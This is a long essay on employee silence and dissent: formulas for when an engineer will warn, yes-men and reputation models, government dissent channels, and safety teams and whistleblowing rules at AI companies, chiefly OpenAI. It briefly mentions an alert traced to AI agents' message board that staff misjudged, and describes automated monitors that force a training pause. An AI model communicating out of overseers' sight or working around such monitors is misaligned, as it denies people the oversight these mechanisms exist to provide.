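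Notice gives a speaker time to stop, as it gave Wood time to walk to the gate. It doesn't help someone who has already spoken. An engineer cannot withdraw a warning that a whole meeting has heard, so she is in the same position as Simon's man halfway across the field. If the person who gave her permission to speak can revoke it retrospectively, it hardly protects her. A permission that he can revoke only for future remarks is stronger than it sounds, even if he can revoke it tomorrow.

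Finally, someone has to judge whether the speaker kept to the terms. A jury decided whether Hurst had paid for his seat, whereas Laud himself sat on the council that dealt with Armstrong.

Suppose an engineer tells a launch meeting that a safety test went worse than the official summary suggests, and within three days her manager wants to dismiss her. The table compares four protections she might have had: a manager's assurance that she can speak freely, a company policy against retaliation, a contract clause promising not to dismiss her for safety warnings, and a statute forbidding such dismissals.

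| | Manager's assurance | Written policy | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke it? | The manager, his successor or his superiors | Senior management | Nobody, without her consent | The legislature |
| What does it cost to revoke or break? | The team's trust | Trust across the company, and perhaps bad publicity | Damages and legal fees | Legal penalties for the company; a public fight for the legislature |
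| How much notice does she get of a change? | None | As much as the company chooses | She has to agree to it | The time it takes to pass a bill |
| Can a change reach Monday's warning? | Yes | Yes, if the company reinterprets its policy | Only if she agrees | Only if the repeal applies to past events |
| Who judges a dispute? | The manager | The company | A court or arbitrator | A court or public agency |

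The manager's assurance may be sincere and still fail, because he cannot bind the people above him. If the head of the division wants her gone, the manager can only protest. A policy commits more people, and a company that publishes one may find it awkward to abandon. But policies usually contain conditions. If the policy protects concerns raised "in good faith", the company decides whether hers qualifies, and it can do so after seeing how much trouble she caused.

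The contract and the statute take both decisions away from the company. It cannot rewrite the rule, so she has something close to Hohfeld's immunity against her employer. But that immunity doesn't protect her job. Unless the law makes the dismissal void or lets a court reverse it, the company can still dismiss her and argue about it afterwards. Suppose she would receive $400,000 in damages under the contract, and the delay she is asking for would cost the company $50 million. If the company thought silencing her would keep the launch on schedule, it might regard the damages as a reasonable expense.

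A statute that covered only reports to a government agency would not protect an employee's remark at a meeting, however hard the statute was to repeal. She would still depend on her manager's promise not to punish her for it.

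## When an employee with bad news will speak

An engineer who relies on her manager's promise has to guess whether he will keep it. She also has to guess whether a warning would do any good, because she could lose her job over one that changes nothing. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates how the two guesses combine.

Suppose she has found a flaw in a system that her company is about to release. Let *a* be the chance that her warning changes the decision, and *V* the value she places on changing it. Let *r* be the chance that someone punishes her for speaking, and *L* what the punishment would cost her. She speaks if

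*a·V > r·L*

In this example, *L* is 100 and represents her job and her unvested shares. If the flaw is minor, fixing it takes an afternoon. Her manager is as likely as not to agree (*a* = 0.5) and has hardly any reason to resent being told (*r* = 0.005). She values the fix at 2. Speaking then has an expected benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 0.5, so she reports the flaw.

If the flaw is bad enough to stop the launch, she cares ten times as much about it (*V* = 20). But management is less likely to do what she wants (*a* = 0.2) and far more likely to punish her for asking (*r* = 0.1). The expected benefit of speaking is 4 and the expected harm to her is 10, so she keeps quiet, and the company hears only about the minor flaw.

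Management could get the second report by lowering the chance of punishment below 4 per cent, or by raising the chance that it acts on such a warning above 50 per cent. A promise not to retaliate affects only the right-hand side of the formula. If she believes the launch date is fixed whatever she says, *a* is zero, and the effort of writing the report would be enough to deter her even with no risk of punishment.

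MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* describes research consistently finding that the more courage people think an act requires, the less often anyone does it.

### What leaders can learn from silence

Suppose that one release in ten has a grave flaw, and that staff never report a flaw that isn't there. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are flawed. If staff would report a grave flaw 30 per cent of the time, leaders hear about 30 of them and hear nothing about the other 970 releases, 70 of which are flawed. When leaders hear nothing about a release, the chance that it has a grave flaw is therefore still 7.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all releases. If staff would report a grave flaw 90 per cent of the time, 10 of the 910 releases without a report are flawed, or 1.1 per cent. A chief executive who assumes the 90 per cent rate when the true rate is 30 per cent underestimates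 the danger of a release without a report more than sixfold.

He may well make that mistake, because people at both companies bring him minor problems. In an article that BusinessDay reprinted, James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison argue that bosses often fail to notice self-censorship partly because their employees do sometimes speak up.

Actual reporting rates can be low. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) describes a survey of about 42,000 federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, 35 per cent had not reported it. A third had told their immediate supervisor, but only 9 per cent had told a senior agency official.

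Directors of an AI company are in a similar position. The company's safety framework is its published set of rules for managing severe risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out the framework know more about whether the company is following it than senior managers or the board do.

### When a patron keeps his promise

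The chance of punishment depends on the patron, who has his own reasons to keep his word. Suppose frank speech is worth *v* to him each quarter. He cares a little less about next quarter than this one, so he multiplies next quarter's benefits by *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, the following quarter's by *δ*², and so on. If he punishes a frank speaker and her colleagues realise it, they stop speaking frankly for good. He then loses *vδ* + *vδ*² + *vδ*³ + …, which adds up to *vδ*/(1 − *δ*).

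Her colleagues may not realise it, though. Let *d* be the chance that they recognise the punishment for what it is. The patron keeps his promise as long as

*one-off gain from punishing < d·v·δ/(1 − δ)*

| Situation | *v* | *δ* | *d* | Largest gain he will forgo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient patron, open punishment | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 90 |
| Patient patron, good pretext | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 |
| Impatient patron, open punishment | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

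A manager can reduce *d* by waiting three months and blaming a reorganisation. His *δ* is low if he expects to change jobs soon or thinks the next launch will decide whether the company survives.

The patron's gain from punishing her depends on the news. Suppose the gain is 5 when she reports a minor flaw and 60 when her news threatens a launch, since getting rid of her might keep the launch on schedule and would please the colleagues she has embarrassed. A patient patron who cannot hide a punishment won't punish her in either case. If he has a good pretext, he still won't punish her for reporting the minor flaw, but he will for the news that threatens the launch. She can work this out too, which is one reason for her to expect a higher *r* when the news is worse.

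The limit of 90 also assumes that staff never forget a punishment. If staff turnover restores candour after three quarters, the patient patron loses only 24.4 by punishing someone openly, so the engineer with news of the grave flaw is in danger even without a pretext.

Federal employees who suffered for reporting something mostly described punishments that a manager could explain away. Of those who told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they had been identified as the source of a report, 44 per cent said nothing had happened to them and 22 per cent said they had suffered a reprisal. Of the about 400 people who described reprisals or threats in more detail, 64 per cent said colleagues or managers had shunned them, 50 per cent said they had received a poor appraisal and 9 per cent said they had been fired. These are the employees' own perceptions, and a survey of current staff will miss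 most people who lost their jobs for good.

Coworkers may recognize retaliation even when the pretext for it would satisfy a tribunal. In *Breaking the silence*, a study of mistreatment at work, one interviewee describes a colleague who reported a supervisor for verbal abuse. Nothing happened to the supervisor, but someone began documenting the colleague's every small mistake. His performance rating dropped and he missed a promotion. The interviewee said, "After that, nobody reports anything."

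Staff can also mistake a fair dismissal for a reprisal, and then they stop talking to a patron who has kept his promise. An honest patron therefore has a reason to let someone independent check his grounds for dismissing a critic.

### Honest advisers with a reason to lie

So far the engineer has either told the truth or kept quiet, but she could also slant her report. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how a company can encourage this just by trying to reward good work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as how often a safeguard fails. He has a rough estimate, and an employee can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, he can judge her work only by how close her answer comes to his.

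She then has a reason to find out what he thinks. If her tests show the safeguard failing 8 per cent of the time and she believes he expects 2 per cent, reporting 4 per cent will make her look more competent than reporting 8. This can happen even if her boss is not vain and does not dislike bad news. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to keep its workers honest by giving up incentive pay.

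Hanson doubts that this describes real yes-men. A boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually announce theirs. Hanson suggests that these bosses have superiors of their own, who think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the trade-off, showing that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and the truth from an employee. If they are right, the problem is badly designed incentive pay, which a firm can fix rather than abandon.

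In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser may lie even though she wants exactly what the decision maker wants and nobody rewards or punishes her. The decision maker suspects she might be biased, meaning she would give the same advice whatever the evidence. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she tells a policy maker this, he will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects.

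A safety engineer has the same problem if her chief executive suspects some of his safety staff of wanting to delay everything. Biased engineers recommend delay more often than honest ones, so whenever she recommends it she looks more likely to be biased. Morris proves that, in his model, this is true even when events show that she was right, although being right can reduce the damage.

She minds because she wants him to believe her next time. Morris works out how much an adviser's word counts on the last occasion she gives advice, when she has no reputation left to protect. Let *λ* be the chance, in the decision maker's view, that she is honest, and *γ* the chance that an honest adviser's evidence is correct. If he began by thinking danger and safety equally likely, a warning raises his estimate of the danger to

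*(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ)*

Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a launch is dangerous, and an engineer whose evidence is right 90 per cent of the time warns him against it. If he is 90 per cent sure she is honest, her warning raises his estimate to 83 per cent. If he is only 50 per cent sure, his estimate rises to 63 per cent. An engineer who expects a more dangerous launch next year might therefore approve this one to protect her credibility. Morris shows that if she cares enough about the later decision, her advice on the earlier one conveys no information, and the chief executive loses as much as she does.

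Concern for reputation also has benefits. It makes biased advisers more careful and can help the decision maker identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be greater or smaller than the harm, depending on the circumstances. The pressure also does not always favour the popular answer. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, describe conditions in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side to protect their reputations. In Morris's model, the direction of the pressure depends on which bias the listener suspects. If a board thought that engineers favoured launches because they owned shares, an honest engineer would have a reason to recommend delay too often.

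A rule against retaliation does not prevent this, because the chief executive who discounts her advice is drawing a reasonable conclusion from what he knows, not punishing her.

### When acting on a warning exposes its source

A board that takes warnings seriously can make them more dangerous to give. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a situation in which one person may be misbehaving, another can see it, and a principal can step in but has to rely on the witness. Suppose the head of a division is hiding bad test results and only one engineer knows. He threatens to retaliate against her if the board ever investigates. If the board investigates only when she complains, he will know from any investigation that she complained.

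It can be proved that a principal who responds too closely to complaints about a division head may stop receiving them. The principal does better to sometimes investigate when nobody has complained and sometimes hold back when somebody has, so that the division head cannot tell whether an employee complained.

In the first formula, this means raising *a* can also raise *r*. Suppose a new board is more likely to act on the engineer's warning about the grave flaw, so *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but its investigations expose her and *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Speaking would now gain her 12 and lose her 15, so she still keeps quiet. The board may then conclude that there was nothing to report.

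An experiment at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh suggests how much this kind of fear can conceal. The firm's senior managers wanted to know to what extent supervisors were harassing workers, and researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone, according to VoxDev. They asked some workers directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) found that this method increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, of sexual harassment by 271 per cent and of threats by 45 per cent.

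When asked directly, only 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment. The rate rose to nearly 6 per cent when their answers were better protected, so direct questions had missed about three-quarters of the cases that workers were willing to report with that protection. Reports of threats, which workers made far more readily when asked directly, rose much less.

Heavier penalties for the wrongdoer do not necessarily lead to more reports. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an abuser with several potential victims. When he faces a very heavy punishment, each victim's decision to report depends more on whether she expects the others to report, and the reports can become almost worthless as evidence. The paper proposes reducing the punishment as one of several remedies.

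### Fear and futility

Psychologists distinguish keeping quiet out of fear from keeping quiet because speaking seems pointless. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, calls the first *quiescent* or *defensive* silence and the second *acquiescent* silence. Fear corresponds to a high *r* or *L* in the formula, and futility to a low *a*. Surveys usually separate the two by asking people who kept quiet to rate possible reasons. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, Swedish managers rated statements such as "nothing would have changed anyway" and "fear of negative consequences".

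Futility is often a more common reason for silence than fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 per cent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking seemed futile, and 20 per cent because they feared the consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from an article that Burris co-wrote, along with a study of a large multinational in which futility was 1.8 times as common as fear. The six-point gap in the Cornell survey is fairly small, given that the survey included only 439 full-time employees.

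The Merit Systems Protection Board's much larger survey found a wider gap. The Board asked federal employees what would affect their decision about whether to report wrongdoing if they came across it the next day. Fifty-four per cent said that believing nothing would be done would matter to some or a great extent. Thirty-seven per cent said the same about being suspended, demoted or fired, and 39 per cent about some other kind of retaliation.

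These surveys probably understate how afraid employees at an AI company would be to report a flaw serious enough to stop a launch. The Cornell and multinational figures cover everyday problems and ideas, which few managers would punish anyone for raising. The federal survey did ask about wrongdoing, but federal employees have had legal protection against reprisals since 1978. Even so, when asked what would encourage them to report something, 80 per cent wanted their names kept confidential and 62 per cent wanted protection from reprisal, while 90 per cent said it would be important that someone acted on the report.

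The two reasons are also hard to separate in practice. If a company ignores a complaint about a manager, the manager stays in charge of the person who complained. Everyone who watched the colleague's case in *Breaking the silence* had grounds for both beliefs.

Researchers also don't agree on how to measure silence. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* covers 76 studies, and only nine of them used the most common general scale of motives for silence. All such scales depend on people knowing why they kept quiet and being willing to say so. An employee who kept quiet out of fear might prefer to tell a researcher that speaking up was pointless.

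### Conscience, loyalty and patrons who want the truth

Many people do not weigh a warning according to the formula. In the federal survey, 97 per cent said that a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, and only 16 per cent said that a cash reward would be. Some of this concern belongs in *V*, since a person who wants to save lives values a changed decision highly. But some people will speak even when they expect to fail, because they could not live with having said nothing. For them the left-hand side needs a second term for conscience, which does not depend on *a*. The engineer with the grave flaw had 4 on the left-hand side and 10 on the right, so she would speak if a clear conscience were worth more than 6 to her.

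An engineer who is loyal to her company may speak up to save it from a disaster or keep quiet to save it from a scandal. About a third of the federal employees said the thought of getting someone into trouble would influence them, and about as many said the same about looking disloyal. A promise to protect the employee who speaks would not help with the first worry.

The most common worry among employees in the federal survey, mentioned by 74 per cent, was whether they had enough proof. The formula leaves this doubt out because it assumes the engineer knows how serious the flaw is. The OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the agents' message board in June 2026 had the evidence but misjudged it.

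Some patrons want to hear the truth and have nothing to gain from punishing a critic, but their staff can judge them only by what they say and do. After a run of flops, the film producer Samuel Goldwyn is supposed to have told his staff to say exactly what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job". Levitt and Snyder (1997) open *Is no news bad news?* with this remark and show that even a manager who sincerely wants early warnings has to pay for them.

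In their model, an employee works on a project, and his manager cannot see how hard he works. Partway through, he learns privately how likely the project is to succeed. If the manager won't use this information in a way that affects the outcome, getting it costs her nothing, because she can pay him according to how the project turns out and he has no reason to hide what he knows. But if she cancels the project, nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her evidence about how hard he worked.

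She therefore has to reward bad news directly. The best contract pays most for success, least for a failure that the employee did not warn her about, and something in between for an early warning. Suppose these payments are 100, 20 and 60. An employee who says nothing can expect 20 plus 80 times the chance of success, so he will warn her when he thinks that chance is below 50 per cent. If the payment for a warning is only 30, he keeps quiet until the chance falls below 12.5 per cent. A larger payment brings earlier warnings, but it also weakens his reason to work hard, because he loses less by failing.

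Levitt and Snyder find that the manager should limit the damage by committing in advance to let some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money. If she cannot make that commitment credible, she may do better to stop asking for early warnings. A film studio can make the commitment because the money it loses is its own. An AI company could hardly promise to go ahead with some releases it expected to harm other people, so it would have to rely more on pay, for instance by giving a team its full launch bonus when the team's own tests stop the launch.

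## Official dissenters in governments and companies

A company can also make criticism somebody's job. If it pays an engineer to find fault with launches, her manager can hardly call her disloyal for doing so and is probably less likely to punish her, though he may still not act on what she finds.

Manfred Kets de Vries, a psychoanalyst and professor of management, uses the term *organizational fool* for someone who tells a leader what everyone else has stopped mentioning, and jokes about it so that the leader can bear to listen. He thinks this protects leaders from hubris, the overconfidence that power encourages. His essays in *Leaders, Fools and Impostors* (2003) are about how power distorts the relationship between leaders and followers. According to ESMT Berlin, a business school, he believes executives get less honest feedback as they rise because people tell the powerful what they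 want to hear.

The fool does not need an official post. In Roland Berger's *The curse of the narcissistic leader*, Kets de Vries says he tells the coaches he trains to be "insultants" rather than consultants, a little like Lear's Fool. He also warns against the "hungry coach", who has come to depend on one organisation's fees. A staff engineer is in a similar position from her first day, because one company pays her salary and holds her unvested shares. A leader who rages at bad news presumably needs a fool more than most leaders do, but is less likely to keep one. Kets de Vries argues mainly from his experience of advising executives, but psychologists have tested a narrower version of the idea in the laboratory.

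### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because she was asked to, whether or not she agrees with it. The name comes from the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know whether a devil's advocate helps a group as much as someone who really disagrees.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of one experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned that two other people shared the participant's preference for a low sum. A third person, B, either agreed with them or argued for a high sum. When B dissented, participants believed either that B meant it or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments, and B's dissenting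 arguments were identical in both conditions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts, separating participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

One possible reason was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. To test this, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. This time they measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The last comparison matters most for official critics because that devil's advocate believed what she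 was saying, and being asked to say it still made her dissent less effective.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. But her experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and a group with more ideas may still make the wrong decision.

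Other researchers have defended assigned dissent. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups enjoyed working together more. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others used *dialectical inquiry*, in which people argue for two opposing plans. The devil's advocate groups based their plans on better assumptions but took longer.

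These results are compatible with Nemeth's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Assigning a critic is quicker than finding a sincere one, since a manager cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely.

### Why listeners discount an official critic

A leader can turn a sincere critic into an official one. George Ball, an under secretary of state, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War, but President Johnson's circle came to treat him as its devil's advocate and continued the escalation. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House at the time, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues regularly invited him to speak. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good about having given his side a full hearing.

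Ball's colleagues knew what he was going to say. Suppose, as before, that one release in ten has a grave flaw, and that a safety reviewer objects to nine in ten of the flawed releases. If she also objects to one in ten of the sound ones, her objection raises the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If she objects to six in ten of the sound ones, it raises the chance only to 14 per cent. If she objects to every release because that is her job, the chief executive learns nothing from her objection.

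A leader might believe that his official dissenter objects to most things even when she doesn't. He then has little reason to punish her or listen to her, so she may be secure in her job because she lacks influence, a problem that natural fools at court also had.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In April 1970 about 250 employees of the US State Department, 50 of them career diplomats, signed a statement opposing the new bombing campaign in Cambodia. President Nixon's impulse was to "fire the sons of bitches", according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, but the department resisted and they kept their jobs. In February 1971 the department told its officers that they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty", Sara Berndt and Holly Holzer write in The Foreign Service Journal (2023). This became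 the Dissent Channel, through which staff can send disagreements about foreign policy to the Secretary of State.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, requires no clearance for dissent messages. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house think tank, must immediately give copies to the Secretary and other senior officials, acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in a performance evaluation. Anyone who retaliates or reveals the author's name to unauthorised people faces discipline. The Inspector General's office investigates complaints.

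In Hohfeld's terms, the author has a claim against her supervisors, and if they break the rules, someone other than her supervisor investigates. But she has no immunity, because the chapter bases the channel on the Secretary's authority to manage the department, so a Secretary can rewrite it. The Policy Planning Staff can also reject messages that fall outside the rules, such as those about management rather than policy.

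Staff have used the channel sparingly. A tally in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) lists 75 messages during Jimmy Carter's four years as president, about 19 a year, and 84 during the twelve years of Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, or 7 a year. Only one message arrived in 2002, and one in 2008. Fear may explain the decline, but so may the creation of other channels. About 50 of the first 200 messages concerned general topics such as housing allowances, and Berndt and Holzer write in the same journal that staff later got other ways to report waste, fraud and mismanagement.

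The known cases of pressure involve policies that mattered a great deal to the White House. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, urged Washington to condemn the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), he did not know that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a secret go-between with China. Blood was right about the killings, and Washington recalled him within months.

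In January 2017, State Department officials drafted a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries, and his press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* called this a thinly veiled threat. Under the department's manual, its own staff could be disciplined for retaliating against dissenters, but the rule did not cover a White House press secretary.

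Opinions differ on whether the channel changes policy. An essay in the same 2011 issue of The Foreign Service Journal argues that it has done little to affect foreign policy and has succeeded mainly at "quelling internal dissent" in a way the public could support. A diplomat who resigned in 2003 wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that he thought leaving had given his dissent more effect than a message would have. Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, reply in the same journal that messages have led to policy reviews, changed timetables and influenced how leaders later thought about a problem. Because of their jobs, they know more about the channel than most critics but also have more reason to defend it. Many of the messages that could settle the question are still classified.

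How the State Department treats dissent depends largely on who is Secretary. Antony Blinken said in 2021 that he read and responded to every dissent, according to The Foreign Service Journal, and union officials praised his department's openness in GovExec's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023). In 2025 more than 700 officials signed a dissent cable to his successor, Marco Rubio, opposing the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency. The cable reached the press in The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), one signatory, Andrea Capellán, said Rubio publicly denied that the cable existed, and another, Eric Burkett, said he was proud to have signed "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". The journal credits the cable with prompting questions from Congress, but the administration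 still dismantled USAID.

Despite all this, the State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of its manual revised in April 2026, still tells embassy staff that they may use the channel without fear of penalty. But the department has also started rating diplomats on their "fidelity" to the administration. In the American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a survey of more than 2,100 members, 77 per cent called the new rating a major or moderate concern. The association is the diplomats' union and its members chose whether to answer, so the figure may overstate diplomats' concern. The rating lets a supervisor who resents a dissent give its author a low mark for fidelity without mentioning the dissent.

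### Open letters at the EPA and the NIH

Other agencies have dissent channels too. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* (2020) reviewed six channels and found that many employees thought them a waste of time and feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. In June 2025, staff at two agencies criticised their leaders in public instead.

About 90 employees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, signed the Bethesda Declaration by name, and many more signed anonymously. The declaration opposed cuts to research grants and staff. They addressed it to the director, Jay Bhattacharya, who had co-written a dissenting declaration about Covid lockdowns in 2020 and had told the Senate that dissent was the essence of science. He said the signatories misunderstood some of his policies but that respectful dissent was productive,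 and he met some of them in July.

Three weeks after the NIH letter, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a similar declaration, and more than 170 signed it by name. Within days the agency put about 140 of them on leave and said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for employees who undermined the administration's agenda. At the end of August it fired several of them and suspended others without pay. In December 2025 six of the fired employees challenged their dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board.

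Both groups worked for the same administration and had similar complaints, so the difference probably had a lot to do with the two men in charge. Bhattacharya would have looked like a hypocrite if he had punished the signatories at once. But in November 2025 the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the declaration's organisers, on leave. The agency called the leave non-disciplinary, and Norton called it retaliation.

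### Safety teams at AI companies

AI companies also employ official critics. Safety teams assess whether a model is dangerous, and *red teams* attack it to find weaknesses before other people do. Their members usually mean what they say, but an executive can still dismiss a safety researcher's warning as part of the job. This is harder when a red team has made the model write working malicious code in front of him, because the code works regardless of who asked for it. Warnings are easier to dismiss when the critic offers a judgement, such as that the tests were too short or that nobody understands why the model behaved as it did.

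The company also decides whether the team exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and that responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risk had passed to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats the report and adds OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts agree that the work is divided by subject but disagree about whether the team still exists.

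Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for this. As The Next Web points out, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while a specialist working beside the engineers sees problems earlier. Nemeth's results also give some support, because an objection from a colleague on the project may sound less routine. But that colleague also shares the project's deadline, and may answer to someone whose success depends on meeting it. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI had decided in July to put a single executive in charge of both research and safety.

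Nobody appears to have lost a job in the Preparedness change. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself. A rule against retaliation would therefore not have applied, even if an executive had wanted to get rid of a troublesome team. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company reorganises a team out of existence after its staff complain in public, then announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI described the Preparedness reorganisation as streamlining, and no evidence has emerged that it was a response to a warning.

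OpenAI did act on bad news soon afterwards. It judged that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that committed it to pausing development at that point. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the resulting pause in development was the company's first over safety. The pause is evidence that the process could still stop work after the team had reportedly gone. It is weaker evidence about the new structure, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and members of the old team may have done much of the assessment before July. The attack on Hugging Face had also made continuing much harder to defend.

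The company announced another change in August that relies less on anyone's standing. Automated monitors must now alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Those staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this kind of rule, a worried engineer would not have to persuade anyone to stop. In June, the on-call staff who traced an alert to the agents' message board let the test continue.

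## What AI companies promise staff who raise concerns

An automatic pause helps only when a monitor can recognise the danger. An engineer who thinks a new model's safety tests were too short has to tell somebody, and her employer wrote most of the rules on how she may be treated afterwards. OpenAI's rules first drew wide attention in 2024 because of the agreements it asked departing staff to sign.

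### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement if they wanted to keep their vested equity, according to The Information. Vox, which broke the story, reported that the agreement lasted for life and that signers could not reveal that it existed. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so employees cash them in at sales the company arranges, and the exit papers also let OpenAI exclude people from those sales. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign, expecting to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

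Someone who has resigned no longer has to fear dismissal. OpenAI's exit agreement gave the company leverage over former employees when their knowledge was still fresh and they would otherwise have been freest to talk.

Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Even if nobody lost a share, the threat could still keep people quiet, much as the slave in Pettit's example defers to a master who never punishes him. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except those it had also promised not to disparage. The release protects them more than a change of policy would, because a company cannot reimpose a promise on someone it has released unless that person agrees.

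In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. Their letter argued that ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

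1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

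The last principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories limited it by accepting that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first.

A second dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent reports to regulators. That October, it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of the policy was public relations.

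### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's first policy on raising concerns was three pages long. On 12 January 2026 the company published a thirteen-page replacement (OpenAI, 2026), which applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to it. The new policy mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

OpenAI's policy defines an *AI safety concern* as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in red-teaming and weak safeguards against misuse. The definition is wide enough that an engineer who thinks the tests were too short does not have to identify a broken law or company rule.

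*Misconduct* is a separate category with its own procedure. It covers breaches of the law and of company policy, but a breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts only if it was intentional. If a team carelessly skips a test that the Preparedness Framework requires, the engineer who notices would normally have to report it as a safety concern, which has a weaker procedure.

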